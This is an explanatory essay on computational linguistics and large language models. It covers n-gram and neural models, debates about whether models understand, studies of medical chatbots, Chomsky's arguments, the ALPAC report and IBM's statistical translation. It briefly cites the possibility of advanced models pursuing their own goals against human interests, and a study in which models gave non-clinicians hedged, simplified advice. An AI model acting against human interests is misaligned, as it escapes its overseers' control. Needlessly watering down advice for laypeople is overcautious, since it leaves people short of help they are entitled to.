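# How computational linguistics came to judge large neural language models

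## What the field is, and three questions about understanding a model

Computational linguistics is the study of language by computational methods. Some researchers build programs that translate, transcribe speech or answer questions, others use programs to find out how languages work, and many do both. The field's researchers now spend most of their time on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who have studied language and machines for decades disagree about whether these models understand anything they produce.

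### The fields and what each is after

The names "computational linguistics" and "natural language processing" (NLP) overlap, and researchers use them loosely. NLP means building and studying computer systems that process or produce human language. For many purposes, the two names refer to the same people, who go to the same conferences. The main conference is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's chief scholarly society. The ACL defines its subject as "the scientific study of language from a computational perspective" and allows for two motives. A researcher may want a computational explanation of something in language, or may just want a component for a working system.

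Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, use that difference in motive to distinguish two senses of "computational linguistics". In the broad sense, it covers all work that joins computers and human language, including NLP, and in the narrow sense, only work whose purpose is to learn about language. Someone who runs a grammar-analysing program over three centuries of letters to see when a construction fell out of use is doing computational linguistics in the narrow sense, while someone who builds a tool to summarise the same letters for a museum is doing NLP, possibly with much of the same software.

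Linguists study what is systematic in human communication and how it varies, whether people speak, sign or write, and they can do this without a computer. They might ask why English speakers accept one word order and reject another, or how a dialect drifts away from its neighbours. Machine learning researchers build programs that get better at a task by adjusting to examples, which can be photographs or chess games as easily as sentences. LLMs are machine learning systems, and, as Opitz and colleagues acknowledge, a person can now do NLP research without traditional training in linguistics. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, NLP is primarily engineering, though it has long had its own societies and conferences, separate from those of artificial intelligence.

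AI safety research is the study of the harm that AI systems might do and how to prevent it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, includes under this heading problems ranging from teenagers' emotional dependence on chatbots to the possibility that very advanced models will pursue their own goals against human interests. Alignment is the attempt to make models act in line with human needs and values. Good average performance is often enough for an engineer but usually not for a safety researcher, who worries about rare bad cases, including ones nobody has yet thought to try.

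### From counting words to a neural network

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word from the words so far. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count. Jurafsky and Martin, in their chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026), start with a collection of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, and "am" comes next in two of them, so the estimated probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. In general, with C standing for a count,

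$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v\,w)}{C(v)}$$

which is the number of times word *w* follows word *v*, divided by the number of times *v* occurs at all. A model that looks back one word in this way is a bigram model. An n-gram model looks back n−1 words.

This works on real text too. In 9,332 queries to a now-defunct restaurant guide for Berkeley, California, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the score for a whole sentence, which is about 0.000031 for "i want english food". The counts reflect English grammar, since the word after "to" is usually a verb. They also reflect what people in Berkeley like to eat, since "chinese" follows "want" six times and "english" only once. The table of counts doesn't separate these two kinds of fact.

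Counting fails as the context gets longer. Most readers could continue "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" with "blue" or "clear". Counting would require many copies of the whole phrase, and even the entire web is too small to supply them, because people keep producing new sentences. Counting also treats all words as unrelated, so a thousand occurrences of "a hard decision" add nothing to the estimate for "a difficult decision".

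A neural network avoids both problems because it computes the probabilities instead of looking them up. It first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so most of what the network learns about "hard" also applies to "difficult". The network then passes the embeddings through many layers of simple arithmetic, mainly multiplication by adjustable numbers called parameters, to produce a probability for each possible next word. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a 2017 design for arranging this arithmetic.

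Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Their example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one of these words at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The program repeats these steps for each new word. The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers.

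Training sets the values of the parameters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the procedure for readers with no technical background. The parameters start as random numbers, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training program takes a stretch of real text, such as "The cat is on the", compares the network's probabilities with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable. After billions of such steps, the model is fluent. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the right word. In the earlier example, the error would be 0.82 if the text continued with "all" and 2.53 if it continued with "that", so the less probable word leads to a larger correction.

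Real systems work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics"). They are also very large; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged.

A network fresh from this process continues text rather than answering questions. When researchers prompted an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the network further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. The finished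 chatbot still only assigns probabilities to the next token. The further training changes which continuations are probable, and somebody at a company decided what counted as a better response. Developers can also let certain outputs start other programs, such as a web search or a payment. A model that can do this is called an agent.

### What "understanding a model" can mean

The phrase "model understanding" is ambiguous. It can mean a model's understanding of something or a person's understanding of the model. A person can understand a model by knowing how it works inside or, as most drivers understand a car, by knowing what to expect of it. So the phrase covers three questions: whether a model understands language, how it produces its output, and what it will do in a given use. People arguing about LLMs often switch between these questions, even within a sentence.

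Suppose a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Someone types the full story into a chatbot, which correctly replies that this could be bleeding around the brain and that he needs emergency care.

A chatbot's correct reply is weak evidence that it understands what it has been told. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a good response to every possible input. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an adult human's, but most philosophers deny that the machine, now usually called Blockhead, would be intelligent, because it only looks things up. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs can memorise a great deal of their training text, which may include the very questions used to test them, a problem known as data contamination. They argue that LLMs are still more than Blockheads, because they also blend patterns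 from their training text into new output.

The common opposing argument, that a chatbot can't understand anything because it only predicts the next word, is no better. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy, and compare it to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The low-level description is true, but it doesn't settle what the parts can do when put together in the right way. People also disagree about what "understand" requires. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the word implies something incorrect about the kind of agency a language model has. Others hold that no system with access to text alone could understand, however good its answers. These disputes are partly about a concept, so testing models on more medical questions won't resolve them.

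How the network produced the reply is a separate question that needs experiments. It might have reproduced a passage from a medical textbook, relied on a strong association between "sudden", "severe" and "headache" and the name of one condition, or weighed the symptoms against several candidate diagnoses. All three would produce the same sentence, so researchers have to look inside the network. Some train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word, from the network's internal values. Others change those values and watch what happens to the output. Work that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it is called mechanistic interpretability, and much of it comes from people close to AI safety. Jurafsky and Martin report one finding from research of this general kind, that certain components of a network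 link the object of a verb to its verb, as with "funds" and "plug" in "plug a few diversified mutual funds". This is real knowledge about how the network works, though it would not help the student with the headache much. Two people could accept it, and every other finding like it, and still disagree about whether to call the result understanding.

Studying what happens when people use chatbots for medical advice requires human participants. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 adults in Britain one of a set of medical scenarios, including the cinema headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The study randomly assigned participants to work with one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario directly,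 the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants working with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than in the group using their usual methods. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that information was lost between participants and models. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out some of the relevant information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases, but participants often failed to include it in their answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, yet one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

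A benchmark, which is a fixed test set with a score for comparing systems, would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues collected medical exam questions on the same topics, and the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how participants fared. Simulated patients, themselves LLMs, were also a poor guide. The participants were acting a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Developers have also replaced all three models with much stronger ones, so the size of the gap may well have changed. Adam Mahdi, one of the study's two supervisors, told Science News, for *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". The experiment measured the difficulty people had. His remark about medical knowledge is closer to a claim about what a model knows, and the 94.9%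 figure is the evidence for it.

Studies from later in 2026 also found unexpected effects when people used the models. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor, then checked the clinical records. Those patients' visits led to fewer prescriptions, and 24.7% of the visits involved a diagnostic test, compared with 21–22% for patients without the chatbot. Models from different developers also varied widely in how cautious they were about medicines. The researchers attribute this to design choices, since the medical evidence is the same for everyone. That seems mostly right, although accidental differences in training data could also explain some of the variation.

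*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analyzes 35,055 responses from 41 models to mental health questions. The researchers kept the clinical facts fixed and changed only who was asking: a professional with a patient, someone looking after a relative or friend, or the person with the symptoms. Many models advised clinicians much as a colleague would and gave everyone else hedged, simplified advice. The models' ratings of treatments were an imperfect guide to their recommendations. They mostly recommended treatments they rated well, but when the question was about one particular type of treatment, they more often named as a first choice something they rated below zero, usually with conditions attached.

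A model's inner workings still matter to the people who use it. Doctors prescribe some drugs based on trials, though nobody fully knows how the drugs work, and a hospital could treat a chatbot the same way. But a trial covers only the patients, wording and model version it included. When the developer releases a new version, or someone tries to mislead the system, the hospital has to extrapolate from the trial, and some knowledge of how the model works would make that less risky. This is a large part of why safety researchers care about interpretability.

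The distinctions also affect who is worth listening to. A linguist with thirty years' experience may have an excellent account of what understanding a sentence involves but no particular insight into whether a new chatbot will send the right people to hospital. An engineer who can closely predict a model's test scores may never have thought hard about what "meaning" is. Some of the disagreement over LLMs probably arises because people use the same word to answer different questions. But experienced researchers also disagree when they ask the same question about the same systems. Why do they, and what should a health minister or hospital manager, who has to rely on these systems and cannot inspect them, conclude from their disagreement?

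## Grammar rules against probability, 1949 to 1988

The way computational linguists judge large language models goes back partly to the 1950s, when researchers were choosing between two accounts of language. One described language as a stream of words whose probabilities could be measured from enough text, and the other as a system of rules to which those probabilities were irrelevant. The rule-based account prevailed, and for about thirty years it shaped both linguistics and most of the programs that handled language.

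### Translation as decoding

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, sent some 30 acquaintances *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum on translating by computer. *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (Hutchins, 1999) calls it probably the most influential publication of machine translation's early days. Weaver had heard about a wartime codebreaker who deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing that it was in Turkish, a language he could not read. The codebreaker had presumably relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations. In the memorandum, Weaver describes looking at a Russian article and thinking that it is "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols".

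Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had just published a mathematical theory of communication that treated text as a sequence of symbols, each with a probability, and he had tried out n-gram models of English. Weaver wanted to apply the same thinking to meaning. The word "fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees it through a hole one word wide can't tell which. If the hole widens to show N words on each side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver wanted people to use counts to find out how large N had to be for different kinds of text. Storing every possible phrase was hopeless, because even with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and N = 2, there are 2,000⁵ five-word phrases, or 32 million billion.

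The mathematician Norbert Wiener told Weaver that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical translation scheme to be very hopeful. Weaver himself thought perfect translation almost certainly unattainable, but expected that a process with a known percentage of error could be built. In the same twelve pages, he proposed both counting and a different approach, which he thought the most promising of all. Languages might be like closed towers built over a common basement, so translation from Chinese to Arabic could go down through some structure that all languages share. Finding that structure would take a great deal of work on the logic of grammar.

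On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. Some of the output survives in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that later advised the US government on machine translation. It includes "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine" and "The price of crude oil is determined by the market." The English is good, but the program was built for a small, fixed set of sentences like these. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA went on to fund machine translation for about a decade. Most projects of the 1950s and 1960s used rules, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. The computers of the time could hardly have done the counting that Weaver wanted, and very little text existed in machine-readable form. So nobody had really tested the statistical programme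 when the best-known argument against it appeared.

### Colorless green ideas

The argument came from Noam Chomsky, a young linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, defines a language as a set of sentences and a grammar as a device that generates all of them and nothing else. Any linguist has only a finite, accidental collection of observed sentences, while speakers produce and understand new ones all the time. The grammar therefore has to project from the sentences people have observed to the ones they would accept. One tempting idea was that the acceptable sentences are simply the statistically likely ones. Chomsky's counterexample is a pair:

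- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, so meaning can't distinguish them. He assumes that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation or writing, so a statistical model must reject both on the same grounds. But English speakers read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list of unrelated words, and they find the first much easier to remember. Chomsky concludes that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically close to English".

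A bigram model shows how this works. None of the four word pairs in the original has been seen, so every count on top is zero:

$$P(\text{original}) = P(\text{colorless}) \times \frac{0}{C(\text{colorless})} \times \frac{0}{C(\text{green})} \times \frac{0}{C(\text{ideas})} \times \frac{0}{C(\text{sleep})} = 0$$

The reversal also consists of four unseen pairs, and its probability is also zero. Against this model, Chomsky is right.

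However, the model also gives zero probability to an ordinary sentence if even one pair of words in it is new. The mistake is to treat an unseen pair as impossible. Statisticians already knew how to avoid this, and a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good had appeared in print in 1953. The crudest fix is to add one to every count. If V is the size of the vocabulary, an unseen pair beginning with the word *v* then has probability 1/(C(v) + V), which is small but not zero.

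This turns out not to help with Chomsky's pair. "Green", "ideas" and "sleep" each come before another word in both strings, so their terms cancel when we divide one probability by the other. What remains is

$$\frac{P(\text{original})}{P(\text{reversal})} = \frac{C(\text{colorless})}{C(\text{colorless}) + V} \Big/ \frac{C(\text{furiously})}{C(\text{furiously}) + V}$$

which depends only on how common "colorless" and "furiously" are. If they are equally common, the two strings get exactly the same score. Removing the zeros isn't enough, and the model also needs some way to carry over what it has learned from one word to similar words.

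Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, did this with hidden classes. In place of a separate probability for each pair of words, the model has 16 classes. Each word *x* leads to each class *c* with some probability, and each class leads to each possible next word *y* with some probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The program learns the classes by finding the values that best fit its training text, in this case newspapers. Suppose the text never contains "colorless green" but often has pairs like "pale blue" and "large red". If "colorless" is otherwise followed by much the same words as "pale", it will lead to the same classes, and "green" becomes a reasonable next word. The model is also far smaller than a full table of word pairs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the full table has 100 million entries, while two tables linking words to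 16 classes have 320,000 in total.

Pereira's model made the original sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Sprouse and colleagues (2018) checked with a different method, based on three-word sequences, and got a factor of about 38. They concede that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair. The two results refute one step in that argument, the inference that sentences never seen before must be equally improbable.

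The conclusion is harder to refute, and Chomsky was more careful about it than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He wrote in a footnote that he did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax, but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. He also objected to models based on classes of words. A string that begins "the man who" and ends "are here" can be ungrammatical even if each end is fine by itself, however many words separate them. A model that looks back only one word, like Pereira's, cannot detect this.

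Probabilities also mix grammar with facts about the world, as the counts from the restaurant queries did. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, lists this among Chomsky's arguments, with the example that "New York" is more frequent than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to grammar. Comparing two strings made of the same words controls for much of this, but a probability alone does not show whether a sentence is grammatical.

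Manning also lists the argument that probabilities describe what people say, whereas linguists want to describe the system in the speaker's mind. This looks to me more like a choice of subject than a finding, and the argument came later. David Lightfoot, who introduced a later edition of *Syntactic Structures*, says Chomsky's earliest texts contain nothing on grammars as mental systems.

### Sentences inside sentences

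Chomsky's other argument concerns finite-state grammars and doesn't depend on probabilities. A finite-state grammar is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and produces one word each time it moves from one state to the next. A small one can produce "the man comes" and "the men come", and if it has a loop it can also produce "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on without limit. Every n-gram model is a finite-state grammar, because its state is the last few words.

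Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), points to English words that come in pairs: "if" requires "then", "either" requires "or", and "man" requires "is" where "men" would require "are". Whole sentences can go between the two halves, and those sentences can contain pairs of their own:

*If either the man who said that the roads are closed is arriving today or the trains are late, then we should wait.*

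The words "if", "either" and "man" open three pairs, and "is", "or" and "then" close them in reverse order. By the time the machine reaches "closed", its state has to determine all three endings. Each opening word had an alternative that would have needed a different ending, so the machine needs at least 2³ = 8 states to keep the combinations apart. With *m* openings it needs at least 2^*m*, which is more than a million for *m* = 20. If nesting in English has no limit, no fixed number of states is enough, so no finite-state grammar, and therefore no n-gram model, can generate all the sentences of English and only those.

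The proof is sound, but it assumes that sentences can nest without limit, and nobody says sentences with twenty levels of nesting. Chomsky answers that if one set a maximum sentence length, a finite-state grammar would exist, since a plain list of sentences is one, but it would be too complex to be useful. That is an argument about what makes a good description. The philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages* that a theory that ignores how short and simple real utterances are leaves out two major features of speech.

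The proof also does not count against probability in general. Chomsky next proposed a grammar of rules that rewrite one symbol as others. A sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a verb phrase becomes a verb and a noun phrase, and eventually the rules yield "the man took the book". A rule that a sentence may become "if", a sentence, "then" and another sentence allows nesting to any depth, because it produces both halves of the pair at once. Probabilities can be attached to such rules, and Suppes did so. Chomsky showed that one family of models had too little memory, and that raw frequency is a bad definition of grammar. *Syntactic Structures* nevertheless concludes that models based on probability offer "no particular insight" into some of the central questions about syntax.

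Many linguists accepted that broader conclusion, and some still use both arguments against LLMs. Chomsky later wrote that linguists would have paid the book little attention without a long review by Robert Lees in the journal *Language*. Zellig Harris, with whom Chomsky had discussed most of the work, wanted grammar and information theory to develop together. Pereira thinks the split that followed was "as much personal and ideological as scientific".

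### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the agencies funding machine translation wanted to know what their money was producing. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. One member was David Hays, a former machine translation researcher and a founder of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which began in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics.

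The committee first asked whether the government needed more translation and concluded that it didn't. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The committee then examined the machines' output. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's project needed human editors to produce useful translations, and the edited result cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology, which contained the kind of mistakes Weaver had hoped a few words of context would prevent. One system listed "onion/bow"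 among the plants, since the Russian word means both. Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and a third translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

The committee made an unfair comparison when it remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the output of ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the earlier program handled only sentences its builders had chosen, while the later ones had to translate whatever text they were given, and two of the four later programs were still prototypes. He also thinks that spending on machine translation research was nearer $12–13 million than the $20 million ALPAC reported. But he agrees that the quality was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

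ALPAC was much more supportive of computational linguistics. It wrote that linguistics "should be supported as science", whether or not it ever improved practical translation, and that people competent in modern linguistics should judge the proposals. Pierce feared that readers would take the report as a reason to end all such research, so he added a statement proposing $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres. He compared the subject's challenges to those of particle physics, with cheaper equipment. He also warned that past work with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive.

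Readers mostly remembered what the report said about translation. Hutchins writes that it ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, and that researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions were still working on it, and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". The report wasn't the only cause, since Georgetown had received no funding after 1963 and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended before ALPAC reported. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. But most of the money for language processing had been for translation, so the cuts also hurt the rest of the field. In 1968 the society dropped machine translation from its name and became the ACL.

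### Systems built by hand

Manning, in *History of Natural Language Processing* (2026), dates the era of hand-built systems from 1970 to 1992. The famous ones each covered a narrow subject. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU took instructions for a simulated robot that moved blocks around, LUNAR answered questions from a database of geological facts, and CHAT-80 answered questions about geography. Pereira was one of CHAT-80's two authors, so he had experience building a rule-based system when he later defended statistics.

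Manning's example of the general method is the sentence "The red apple is on the table". The program first uses grammar rules to group the words into a tree, with "the red apple" as one branch and "on the table" as part of another. It then looks each word up in a dictionary that gives the word's meaning as a piece of logic. "Apple" is a property that a thing may have. "Red" takes a property and adds another to it, "the" picks out the one thing that fits a description, and "on" is a relation with two gaps to fill. The program combines the pieces from the bottom of the tree upwards and ends with

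$$\text{on}\big(\iota x\,(\text{apple}(x) \wedge \text{red}(x)),\ \iota y\,\text{table}(y)\big)$$

where ι means "the one thing such that". It can check this formula against a database and answer whether the statement is true. Every step is open to inspection, and the same few rules would deal with a green book on a shelf.

Phrases such as "the programme on apples" and "the house on fire" need other entries for "on", and the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Peter Norvig's 1986 doctoral thesis shows how much more a program may need to know. His program read a short story about Chang, a boy in a poor Chinese fishing village who sets off with his net to catch fish, "which they could sell". To follow it, the program had to work out that the net is a fishing net, that "which" refers to the fish, and that "they" are Chang and his mother. None of that is in the grammar. Norvig wrote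 that a suitable knowledge base is "a prerequisite for making proper inferences", and somebody had to write that knowledge down. To interpret "The Red Sox killed the Yankees", a program needs an entry recording that a heavy defeat can be described as a killing. Without it, the program either fails to interpret the sentence or concludes that the Yankees are dead.

A programmer can list everything a program needs to know about a world of blocks, but outside that world there is always more to add, and each addition can interfere with earlier ones. Machine translation revived in the 1980s with systems that had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They translated through an intermediate representation, in some cases one meant to be independent of any language, rather like Weaver's basement. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, describes the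 design as a chain of analysers for word forms, then syntax, then meaning, and notes how expensive it was to supply the knowledge for each. Errors also build up along a chain. If four components each get 90% of sentences right, and their mistakes are independent, all four are right on only about 66% of sentences.

### What counted as science

Despite all this, hand-built systems kept their standing for a long time, partly because of how people judged them. Weaver had proposed judging a translation process by its error rate. Chomsky wanted a grammar to be simple and "revealing", meaning that the structures it assigns should shed light on how people use and understand sentences. He also favored writing rules down precisely, pointing out that when an exact theory leads to an absurd conclusion, one can often find the assumption that caused it. When a rule-based program misreads a sentence, its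 author can often find the rule responsible in the same way, which is usually not possible with a table of word counts.

ALPAC had recommended much the same standard to funders. Under it, a statistical program that translated well would have been a useful product with little scientific value, while a program that handled forty sentences for reasons its author could state was a scientific contribution. But an explanation of forty sentences may not explain the language they come from. Popescu-Belis concludes that the simplified translation systems taught researchers little about how people translate, so even these systems did not always meet the standard that favoured them. The idea that a system counts as science if it explains something about language, however well or badly it performs, nevertheless outlasted them.

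## How statistical methods took over, 1988 to 2012

In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for the international conference COLING criticised an IBM paper that proposed to translate by statistics. The reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised this approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Frederick Jelinek, who had headed the IBM group, quoted the review in his speech accepting the ACL's lifetime achievement award, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009). By then, statistical methods dominated both automatic speech recognition (ASR) and machine translation (MT).

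### Speech through a noisy channel

Jelinek had trained in information theory, the subject Shannon founded. As a student at MIT he sat in on Chomsky's lectures with his wife and asked about switching to linguistics, but his adviser told him to finish his doctorate first. He then chose a job at Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett, later a member of the ALPAC committee, wanted help in applying information theory to language. Some months later Jelinek asked when they would start, but Hockett had turned to composing operas.

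In 1972 Jelinek joined a new speech recognition group at IBM. By his account the company feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for everything its customers wanted, and somebody pointed out that recognising speech would use a lot of computing. The group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, which is the basic problem of information theory. The speaker has a string of words *W* in mind. The voice, the microphone and the processing of the signal turn it into a string of sound symbols *A*. The recogniser has only *A*, and it looks for the words that make this product as large as possible:

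$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

This is Bayes' rule without the denominator P(A). The full rule is P(W | A) = P(A | W) P(W) / P(A), but the sounds are the same for every candidate the recogniser considers, so P(A) doesn't affect which is most probable. P(A | W) is the probability of these sounds if the speaker said these words. P(W) is the probability that a speaker would say these words at all, and the group called the part of the program that estimated it the language model.

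Manning applies the same reasoning to the spelling mistake in "versatile acress whose", with typing as the channel. "Actress" and "across" are each one keystroke away from "acress", so the channel barely helps to choose between them. But judging by the two word pairs together, "actress" is about 3,400 times more likely than "across" to appear between "versatile" and "whose".

The group was sure that a good language model ought to use English grammar. Management had lent it three linguists, and one of them, Stan Petrick, said "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, the group fell back on trigrams, which predict each word from the previous two. Many perfectly good triples never occur in the training text, so the program mixed three estimates:

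$$\hat{P}(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Here *f* is a relative frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a sequence of three words never occurs in the text. If the second word is followed by the third 10% of the time, and the third makes up 1% of all words, the third word's probability is 0 + 0.03 + 0.001 = 0.031, so the recogniser can still output it.

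The harder problem was finding text to count. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes how the IBM group, which included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, looked for about a million words of natural English with a vocabulary of only a thousand. IBM's manuals and the Hardy Boys books used too many different words. Fred Damerau, one of the group's three linguists, knew that the US patent office had its laser patents on computer, and their vocabulary was small enough. Later the group got about 100 million words of depositions from the government's antitrust case against IBM.

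They also built a program that corrected sloppy typing. During a demonstration a colleague typed at random, and the program produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting." Because the typing contained no information, the whole sentence came from the language model, which produced decent English on a subject common in its training text. Nobody took this for intelligence. Manning notes that researchers of the time expected machine intelligence to need models of memory, stores of knowledge and systems for planning and reasoning.

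Meanwhile, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), funded a six-year project on speech understanding from 1971. Most of the project's teams used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best system was Dragon, the one exception, which used probabilities. He was hardly neutral, since he later hired its makers. But Church and Mercer (1993) report that the speech community in general had adopted empirical methods over twenty years.

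### Translation without a rule of grammar

Cocke, who struck up conversations everywhere, learned from a man on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings, the Hansards, on computer in both English and French. What happened next depends on who tells it. Jelinek remembered picking out translation as a new field with Mercer on their walks after lunch. Brown said that the group tried it out while Jelinek was on holiday at Cape Cod, and told him on the phone that everything was on schedule. Either way, by 1988 they had put translation into the formula they already had:

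$$\hat{E} = \arg\max_{E} P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$$

The formula is based on the fiction that a French speaker thinks in English and that the English comes out garbled as French, which is Weaver's idea of decoding in mathematical form. P(E) is again the language model, and P(F | E), the translation model, is the probability of the French sentence given an English one. Separating the two lets each model be crude where the other is good. For "la maison bleue", a translation model that ignores word order gives "the house blue" and "the blue house" the same score, but the language model gives the second a higher probability.

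The translation model has to come from the Hansards, where sentences are matched but words are not. The program could calculate translation probabilities by counting word pairs if it had the French and English words matched, but it needs those probabilities to match the words. Koehn (2018), in *IBM Model 1 and the EM Algorithm*, calls this a chicken and egg problem. Expectation maximisation (EM) gets around it by starting with a guess and improving it in rounds.

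The simplest version is IBM Model 1. Take a tiny collection of two sentence pairs:

- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

The program needs t(f | e), the probability that English word *e* produces French word *f*. It starts out knowing nothing, so each English word has probability 1/3 of producing "la", "maison" or "fleur". In each round, it divides every French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current probabilities:

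$$\text{share of } f \text{ going to } e = \frac{t(f \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} t(f \mid e')}$$

The first round splits each French word evenly between the two English words in its pair. In the first pair, "the" gets half of "la" and half of "maison", and "house" gets the other halves. In the second pair, "the" gets half of "la" and half of "fleur". Altogether, "the" has 1 unit of "la", 0.5 of "maison" and 0.5 of "fleur". Dividing these by their total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

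In the second round, "house" starts with probability 0.5 of producing "maison" and "the" with only 0.25, so "house" gets two thirds of "maison" and "the" gets one third. "The" also gets one third of "fleur", by the same calculation, and still gets half of each "la". Its counts are therefore 1 for "la", 1/3 for "maison" and 1/3 for "fleur", and its probability of producing "la" is 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6.

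| | "the" → la | "the" → maison | "the" → fleur | "house" → maison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Round 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Round 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of "the" → la and "house" → maison both approach 1. (The full model also gives each English sentence an invisible empty word, to account for French words with no counterpart. This example omits it.) This happens because "la" turns up wherever "the" does, and once "the" accounts for "la", "house" is the better explanation of "maison". The program is not given any grammar, such as what an article is or that French has nouns.

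Koehn (2006) gives typical values from a larger collection, in which "the" produces "la" with probability 0.453 and "le" with 0.334. Model 1 learns both forms of the article, but it doesn't represent gender and chooses each French word separately, so it can't make the article agree with its noun. This hardly matters for translation into English. The group's 1993 paper extended Model 1 with four more models, which added the positions of words and the number of French words that one English word tends to produce.

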